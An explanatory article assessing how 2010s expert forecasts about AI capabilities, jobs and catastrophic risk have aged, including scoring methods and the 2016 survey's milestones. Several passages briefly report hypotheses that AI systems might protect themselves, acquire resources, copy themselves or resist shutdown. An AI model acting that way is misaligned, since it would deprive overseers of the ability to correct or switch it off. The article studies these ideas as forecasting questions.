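# How well 2010s expert dismissals and endorsements of AI risk have aged

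## What did experts say about AI's future between 2014 and 2018?

Between 2014 and 2018, roboticists, machine-learning researchers, philosophers and economists publicly disagreed about when AI would match human abilities, which jobs and skills it would take over, and whether it could cause a global disaster. Many of them gave dates or probabilities, and some of those dates have now passed.

### What AI could do at the time

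The argument followed a few years of unusually fast progress, mostly from deep learning, a way of training neural networks. These are programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. Given a photograph, the first layer takes in each pixel's brightness, and each later layer produces a more abstract description, until the last one produces a label such as "cat". In training, the program compares its label with the correct one, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly.

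This procedure, backpropagation, was already thirty years old. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, explained in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that backpropagation had originally worked with only two or three layers, so engineers had to design the early processing steps by hand. Large server farms, huge data sets and some new scientific ideas later made deeper networks practical, and these networks learned the early steps themselves.

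The best-known measure of the gain was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories and get five guesses at each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an abrupt drop in error rates. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep network and got 16.4%, while the next-best team got 26.2%. Nearly everyone switched to deep networks the following year, and by 2014 Google's winning entry was down to 6.7%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised on the categories.

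Microsoft researchers beat that human score in February 2015, with an error rate of 4.94%. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), they warned that their result did not mean machines were better than people at vision in general. People made some of their errors because they had to draw fine distinctions, such as among 120 kinds of dog, and others because they forgot that a category existed.

Speech recognition had improved too. On Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, a strong system got 43% of words wrong in 1995 and another got 19.3% wrong in 2000. IBM's researchers reported 8.0% in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), compared with an estimated 4% for people. Learning was also replacing hand-built parts. Older systems needed separate components for background noise, echoes and differences between speakers.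 Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) dropped those components in *Deep Speech* and trained a network to handle these effects directly.

All of this work was on perception, in which a network received a picture or a sound and named it. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, extended deep learning to choosing actions. Go is a board game with about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search one by one, and earlier programs had only reached the level of human amateurs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two networks. One picks out plausible next moves and the other predicts who will win, so the program needs to look ahead only along promising lines. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between experts. Then it played against versions of itself and adjusted according to which moves led to wins, a method researchers call reinforcement learning.

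In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the victory came "a decade earlier than many predicted". One of AlphaGo's moves in the second game was so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess from the rules alone, without human games, and mastered it within hours, as Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond*.

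No AI system could hold a conversation. In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build a "socialbot" that could chat coherently with a person for 20 minutes about subjects such as sport or politics. Amazon's staff thought the goal would take several years to reach. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues reported in *Conversational AI* (2018) that by the end of the 2017 semifinals, half of all chats ended within 1 minute 35 seconds. During that stage, between a fifth and somewhat more than a quarter of the replies were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate. Conversations lasted longer in the finals, where three independent judges evaluated the socialbots, but the 2017 winner averaged only 10 minutes 22 seconds. The 2018 winner averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020).

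Machines also couldn't write a program from a description in ordinary words. *DeepCoder* (2016), one of the more promising attempts, worked from examples instead. The user supplied some inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the system searched for a short program that fitted them, in a small language designed for the purpose. It solved some problems from programming-contest websites, but only the simplest.

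Robotics also lagged. In 2016, a Stanford panel of 17 academics and industry researchers judged that moving around a fixed environment was largely a solved problem, but that handling objects still needed research. The panel wrote in its survey of the field, which appears in AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, that deep learning had barely begun to influence robotics, partly because robots had no equivalent of the millions of labelled photographs on the internet.

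### How the argument became public

Worries about intelligent machines long predate deep learning, but in 2014 they spread from specialist circles to the newspapers within a few months. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an opinion article, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also listed nearer problems, including autonomous weapons and economic dislocation, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the long-term risks.

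That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about why a machine far more capable than people might be impossible to control. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August, as City AM's *Elon Musk* noted. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that in developing it "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported the demon remark and added that Musk wanted international regulation. In December Hawking was asked about the software that helped him to speak, and he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

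This often irritated people who built AI systems for a living. Brooks responded in November on Robohub with *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax and complained about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI".

The debate became more conciliatory in early January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity, gathered researchers and funders at a conference in Puerto Rico. On 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers said that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should also work on making systems "do what we want them to do". The letter was mildly worded and did not use the word "extinction". Four days later, Musk gave $10 million for research of this kind, according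 to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

In the same month Edge.org, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people replied. The invitation mentioned Bostrom and quoted Hawking, so many contributors treated it as a request to take sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected the computer scientists' and software engineers' answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. These answers are a good sample of what technical people were willing to say publicly.

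### The terms of the forecasts

Experts disagreed partly because they used different measures for the same idea. Three terms describe very capable AI, and they are not interchangeable.

Superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's book, means an AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in surveys, is a lower bar, but two surveys defined it differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the earlier survey, defined it as a machine that equals or outdoes a typical person in most human professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dates from the two surveys are therefore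 not directly comparable.

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI, although the researchers thought the two questions logically similar.

A capability forecast predicts what a machine will be able to do, such as drive a lorry on a motorway, whether or not anyone uses it. A deployment forecast predicts how widely people will use a technology or how its use will affect jobs and society, such as half of all lorry drivers losing their jobs. That deployment forecast could fail because of regulation, cost or public distrust even if the machine drives perfectly. The 2016 survey asked for capability forecasts. Its instructions, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*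 reproduces, were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Essays and interviews seldom came with such an instruction, and it is often unclear which kind of forecast the expert meant.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes a global disaster, up to human extinction. "Existential" risk, the term used by Musk and the Edge invitation, covers the worst of these outcomes.

### Four disputes

The forecasts fall into four disputes, which later sections take up one at a time.

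Experts disagreed about when, if ever, machines would match people in every ability. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence was a long way off but would come in the next few decades. Brooks estimated that a machine with its own intentions and a real understanding of the world would take "most likely, centuries".

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote in the Edge collection that he expected AI to replace administrators, engineers, scientists, designers "and of course AI programmers". By contrast, when the Pew Research Center asked experts about employment in 2025, Celia Pearce of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that technology disrupts labor but that there was no historical reason to fear the net effect. Pew's experts were about evenly divided. The most quoted figure in this dispute, that 47% of American jobs were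 at high risk of automation, came from a 2013 study.

The dispute over emotional and social skills drew less attention and was less clearly defined. The computer scientist David Gelernter held that happiness is a state of a physical object and so cannot be computed. The writer Brian Christian thought that questions such as "Will Kate like this necklace?" still needed a human brain, but suggested that by the twenty-second century it might be rude to trouble a person with them. Throughout the dispute, some arguments concerned what a machine can feel, as Gelernter's did, and others what it can work out, as Christian's did.

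Experts also debated the risk of catastrophe. Hawking feared that an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate until people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, responded to such fears in 2016 with a survey of AI researchers. Most of them placed superintelligence more than 25 years away, "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

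### How the camps overlapped

A person's view on one dispute was a poor guide to their view on another, so these people can't be sorted into optimists and pessimists, or into believers in fast progress and doubters.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the warning in *The Independent*, was among the researchers who answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a distant danger is still a danger, and that by Etzioni's logic nobody should worry about climate change either. They pointed out that Bostrom had never called superintelligence imminent. Bostrom suspected that experts gave too little weight to a late arrival when they made their typical estimates. Carpenter, by contrast, expected full AI within decades and admitted that it might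 conceivably destroy humanity, but bet that it would be a force for good.

Experts also treated the risk to jobs separately from the risk of catastrophe. Brooks and Etzioni sat on the 2016 Stanford panel with Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist known for his work on automation. GeekWire summarized the panel's message as an end to "Terminator" nightmares, at least for the next 15 years, and a warning that AI would force some people out of their current jobs. The panel did not forecast mass unemployment, but it thought the economic effects were serious enough that society should already be debating how to share the gains. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* put the need for that debate at the top of its summary.

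The open letter of January 2015 drew support from across the camps more than anything else did. Its signers included Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Russell, but also Etzioni, Brynjolfsson, Facebook AI laboratory head Yann LeCun, and Michael Osborne, one of the two researchers behind the 47% figure. They could all sign because the letter was cautiously worded, and signing it meant agreeing only that safety research was worth doing.

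Many ordinary researchers seem to have held views somewhere in between. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out extremely well for humanity and a 5% chance that it would turn out extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. In the same survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority than it then had, and 12% wanted a lower one.

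## How can a ten-year-old forecast be scored fairly?

Anyone can score a forecast that names an event, a date and a probability, but a forecast that leaves one out is harder to score. In 1977 a forecaster expected the average American car to travel 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which readers can check. In 1964 another expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear what counts as reliable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, took both examples from a collection of old forecasts. He wanted to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but concluded that he could learn little, partly because so many were vague and so few came with probabilities.

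Public statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 have the same defects. Some still allow a clear verdict, but the scorer first has to work out what kind of claim each one makes.

### Sorting the claims

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) counted any statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false, and sorted predictions into four types.

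| Type | What the forecaster claims | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | Something will happen by a certain date | Full AI will come in the next few decades (Carpenter) | The event, or the passing of the date |
| Scenario | If one thing happens, another will follow | If an AI can redesign itself, people will be unable to compete (Hawking) | What happens once the condition holds |
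| Plan | A certain method will achieve a goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating it will produce AI | A serious attempt |
| Issue or general statement | Some or all AI has a certain limit, problem or tendency | No computer can be happy (Gelernter) | Nothing, until someone extracts a testable claim |

General statements need the most work before they can be scored. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a particular sentence about itself. He put no limit on how well a machine might perform, so no performance could prove him wrong. Armstrong and colleagues extracted a weaker claim that events could test, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warned that a scorer must look for the most reasonable testable version of an argument, without exaggerating it to ridicule it or weakening it so that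 it survives the test.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished what an AI could do from what it probably would do. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong's group thought it nearly certain that an AI could develop such drives, but found that the claim that most would rested on several unproven assumptions. The distinction matters for the warnings of 2014, because Hawking said that full AI "could" end the human race. A claim that something could happen is very hard to refute, so a scorer should give it little credit.

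### Four verdicts

The verdict is "borne out" if the event happened as the forecaster described and by the date given, and "failed" if it did not. It is "mixed" if one part of the forecast came true and another did not, or if two reasonable readings give opposite answers. It is "still open" if the date has not passed, if the condition in a scenario has not yet been met, or if nothing so far could have settled it.

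A forecast that combines a claim about capability with a claim about deployment needs a separate score for each. If someone predicted that lorries would be able to drive themselves and would replace their drivers by a certain date, and only the first happened, the overall verdict would be mixed.

When a forecast gives no date, the question it answered sometimes does. Pew asked its experts about employment in 2025, so their answers apply to that year even where they did not repeat it. Forecasts for round dates should get a little leeway. When Armstrong and colleagues checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009, they accepted anything that had come true by 2011, because 2009 was obviously just "ten years from now". If neither the forecast nor the question gives a date, a forecast that something will happen stays open until it does.

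When a forecast describes an event vaguely, the scorer can score it under every reasonable reading. Muehlhauser points out that the forecast is still clearly true or false if the result is the same under all of them.

A missing probability is harder to fix. People use "likely" and "possibly" for very different levels of confidence, and even a bare date can be ambiguous. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that one person may give the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another gives the year by which it is almost certain. Two people with identical beliefs could then name dates decades apart. Such forecasts can still receive one of the four verdicts, but inventing a percentage for them would make the result look more exact than it is.

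### The Brier score

If forecasts are given as probabilities, a scorer can also measure how far off a forecaster was. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first two happen. Counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and their squares are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. The score is the average of the squares, (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04)/3 = 0.11. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

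A forecaster's confidence strongly affects their Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time scores 0.25 if they gave each one a probability of 50%, and 0.41 if they gave each one 90%.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the method for the US Weather Bureau because forecasters could improve their marks under other systems by reporting something other than what they believed. Under this one they can't expect to. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and older scores need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

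A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, where lower is better, while someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. That 0.21 is the baseline, and the difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill.

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, largely because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

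### "No earlier than", "never" and "centuries"

Forecasters who say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year benefit from the same effect. Suppose someone says in 2018 that a new machine will not be on sale before 2021. The forecast comes true if nothing happens for three years, and new technology usually runs late. It also comes true if the machine never appears, because the forecaster did not predict that it would.

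Brooks used this form for many of the dated forecasts he published in January 2018, which a later section scores. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he looks ahead to two of them, about people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and 2036, and expects to tick them off as "having been not wrong". That phrase fairly describes what such a forecast can achieve. The forecast earns more credit if well-informed people were promising an earlier date at the time, as the head of SpaceX was for Mars.

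A forecast is much harder to get right when it gives a latest date as well as an earliest one. Brooks forecast that tourist flights to the edge of space would start taking off more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and no later than 2026. They did not reach that rate before 2022, but he now accepts that the 2026 date was wrong, because one of the two companies involved is still building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights for two years.

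The rule that things run late applies to machinery, regulation and construction, but it has been a bad guide to recent AI capabilities. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a probability of only 2.3%, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. A "no earlier than" forecast about what AI can do is therefore riskier than one about when a robot will be on sale, and it deserves more credit if it holds.

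"Never" is an extreme case of this form. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of uneventful years can confirm it. Brooks's "most likely, centuries" is similar, since events this decade could count against it but could not confirm it before the next century at the earliest. In 2026, either claim can be scored only as failed or still open.

Undated warnings can't be proved wrong. If someone says that AI will one day escape human control, an escape would confirm the warning, but it could still come true however many years pass without one. If the warning is about human extinction, it can't be scored as correct either, because nobody would be left to score it.

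### Why ten quiet years settle little

AI has not caused a global catastrophe since 2016, but this adds very little to the scores of the people who dismissed the risk.

Suppose that in 2016 one person gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and another gave 0.1%. If each spread the risk evenly over the 84 years, the first put the chance of a catastrophe by 2026 at about 1.2% and the second at about 0.01%. The first therefore thought a decade without a catastrophe was 98.8% likely, and the second thought it was 99.99% likely. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.01, so a decade without a catastrophe favours the second person by that factor. An observer who found the two equally believable in 2016 should now favour the second by 50.3% to 49.7%.

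Spreading the risk evenly overstates how much the first decade tests these forecasts, because many people who worried about superintelligence expected it late in the century and gave the first decade less than an even share of the risk. But if someone had put the chance of catastrophe by 2026 at 50%, the quiet decade would count against them by a factor of about two.

The two people's records on other questions are little help in deciding which of them to trust about rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why by comparing two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability, and the other does too but never states anything below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. When the event doesn't happen, each exaggeration adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error, which is much less than the differences due to luck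 on ordinary questions. Someone would need about a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead on the Brier score. Among real forecasters in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk.

Many of the premises can still be scored, because ten years of evidence bears on them even though it hardly bears on the conclusion. For example, people who dismissed catastrophic risk argued that very capable AI was a long way off, and people who warned of it argued that a system might resist being switched off because it could not reach its goal once off.

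Scoring premises has limits, as a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute showed. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Much of their disagreement was about later decades. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and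 the sceptics' was 2450.

Choosing the premises well helps. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find informative questions about extinction by 2100. Based on eight superforecasters' estimates, these questions were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

### How audits go wrong

Even with clear rules, the choice of forecasts can decide the result. Muehlhauser observes that writers list a few old forecasts that look brilliant or a few that look absurd, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. Memorable quotations are also a poor sample. AI Impacts suspects that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that forecasts of early arrival are more likely to be published. Surveys and complete lists are safer because nobody picked the entries after seeing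 how they turned out.

Forecasts also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. A favourite example of early overconfidence is the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original and found that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Another favourite is a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

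The meanings of terms also change. In 2018 a flying car meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, but, as Brooks complains, the term now covers electric helicopters without wheels. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take much longer but are not what people had originally promised. He has a point about the helicopters, but any forecaster could use such a category to rescue a failure. The safeguard is to judge every forecast by what its words ordinarily meant when it was written, and to ignore later explanations. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but they judged him on his 1965 paper, which strongly suggested that progress would soon reach a limit.

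The last difficulty is that the scorer knows what happened. After an event, people tend to feel it was inevitable, and they misremember their own forecasts as correct. Scoring one's own work makes this worse, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists self-scoring among the weaknesses of its own accuracy figures. Kurzweil's case suggests how large the effect can be. Armstrong and colleagues split his forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. The volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, which the researchers considered impressive for such specific claims. Reviews Kurzweil commissioned himself credited him with 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

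An author's reputation can also sway a scorer. Ideally the scorer would not know who made the forecast, but famous quotations can rarely be made anonymous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the forecast came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether the judgement changes. For forecasts from the 2010s, it is more useful to imagine that they came from someone in the opposing camp. For example, a scorer about to mark Etzioni wrong for placing superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon" should first imagine that Bostrom had said it.

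## How accurate were machine-learning researchers about what AI would be able to do?

The best evidence comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in May and June 2016. The respondents gave dates and probabilities for specific tasks, which makes their forecasts unusually easy to score. Those forecasts held up well at first but look much worse at the end of 2026, because AI mastered advanced mathematics decades earlier than the respondents predicted and learned several tasks they had thought easy later than they predicted.

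### What the researchers forecast

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the future of AI, because doing so could have attracted people with strong opinions about it. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country of origin.

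The questionnaire included 32 milestones, specific tasks such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Each researcher received four at random, so only 24 to 52 people answered for each milestone. According to AI Impacts, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, even if none chose to.

Grace and colleagues also split the researchers at random between two wordings of the question. Some named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the rest gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers differed between the two groups, even though both wordings were about the same belief. The typical researcher who named years gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a good school history essay within seven years, while the typical researcher who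 gave probabilities gave it only a 25% chance within ten. Nobody knew which wording led to better forecasts, so the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates they published are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Task or job | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 |
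| Drive a truck | 2027 |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students | 2050 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Do mathematical research that top journals would publish | 2059 |

The three jobs in the table come from separate questions about whole occupations. AI Impacts warns against comparing them directly with the tasks, because people tend to give later dates for a job than for a similar-sounding task. None of the three dates has arrived. Respondents gave a later date for their own job, AI researcher, than for any of the three, and their median estimate of the chance that a machine could do it within ten years was zero.

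### The score in 2023

The researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so their forecasts could be usefully scored well before the decade was over. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because outsiders can't see what a laboratory could have done if it had tried, Levermore counted a task as feasible on a given date if someone had publicly done it within the following year, and so scored the forecasts for only the first five and a half years.

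The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine milestones would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. As a group, the researchers were not consistently too hasty or too cautious. Levermore found that they would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

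Some copies of the post give the original score of 0.19, which Levermore raised to 0.21 two days later after changing two verdicts. StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game, went from met to not met because the best program had beaten nearly all human players but not the very best. Explaining a program's moves in a game to a layperson went from not met to met because ChatGPT turned out to be able to do it. The number of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the researchers had given that milestone a 50% chance, which carries the same penalty whether or not it is met. They had given explaining moves only 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that adds 0.025 to the score, which accounts for the whole change.

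The score depends heavily on one verdict. Levermore judged that AI had not met the school-essay milestone, while other scorers thought ChatGPT already had. Reversing that verdict alone would raise the score to 0.24, barely better than guessing 50% every time.

The comparison with 50% is also lenient. Nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, were met, and a forecaster who had given every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore good at judging how many milestones would be met but added little by predicting which ones. They did have some idea of which ones, since Levermore got a worse score of 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, although he did this only once.

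Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to the researchers. If they gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten, the method uses 10% for the years in between, which is too low. It also ignores anything that laboratories achieved in private or could have achieved but never attempted. Levermore also warned that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

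### A good result, or a lucky one?

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander scored the same milestones in 2023 and was more impressed. He compared the year AI reached each one with the year by which the researchers had given it a 50% chance of doing so. Their estimates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

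Alexander's favourite example was the school essay, which researchers forecast for 2023 and AI achieved that year. But this match depends on how the question was worded. Alexander used the answers of the researchers who had named years. Combining them with the other group's answers gives a date of 2026, so by that measure AI could write essays about three years earlier than forecast.

A second survey worried Alexander himself. In the summer of 2022 Grace put the same questions to 740 researchers, nearly all of them new, and their forecasts were poor. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had been met, all earlier than the new respondents expected, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had been met before the survey. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents forecast a poker win for 2027. ChatGPT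 met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten for a task that seems hard but possible, no matter when they are asked. If so, the typical predicted date should have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. It should not have moved if the researchers had a particular year in mind and had learned nothing new. The predicted date for the median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the two. This makes the good score of 2023 look partly like luck, because five to ten years happened to be about right for many language tasks in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022.

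### Mathematics

The largest revisions in the 2022 survey were to the forecasts for mathematics. The 2022 group forecast 2027 for the Putnam competition and 2037 for mathematical research, 24 and 29 years earlier than the 2016 researchers who had named years. The forecast for research was still much too late.

OpenAI reported a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for a general-purpose model. This did not settle the Putnam milestone by itself, because the olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates. But in the following year AI solved problems on which professional mathematicians had been stuck, and a model that can do that should be able to handle a student contest. The 2016 researchers were forecasting what a laboratory could do if it tried, so there is little doubt that AI could now reach the Putnam milestone. They had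 given this a 5% chance within ten years.

The research milestone is demanding because it requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The median researcher who gave probabilities also put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5%.

By May 2026, peer-reviewed journals had published proofs produced by a system from the start-up Axiom. The system translates a problem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then searches for a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the system sometimes solved an open research problem by itself, with a complete, checked proof, in roughly 24 hours. In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing in total, according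 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

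About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. A successful check means that the proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example of how the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless version in Lean that also allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would let someone write this version but would reject any attempt to prove it.

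Of the 290 results that came with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, leaving about 250 with Lean code that does. One of the 38 is a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its code covers only a corollary, though Xena calls even that "already an impressive achievement".

This satisfies most of the milestone's wording. "Routinely" is fair for a model that made progress on hundreds of open problems in a single release, although that was roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so it was given. Specialists also accept the quality of the work. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who have spent years turning mathematics into computer-checkable form, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". Even mathematicians who accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms accepted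 the level of the work. One of them, Fournier-Facio, told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026) that the company "is now fully participating in high-level research" and should meet the same standards as everyone else.

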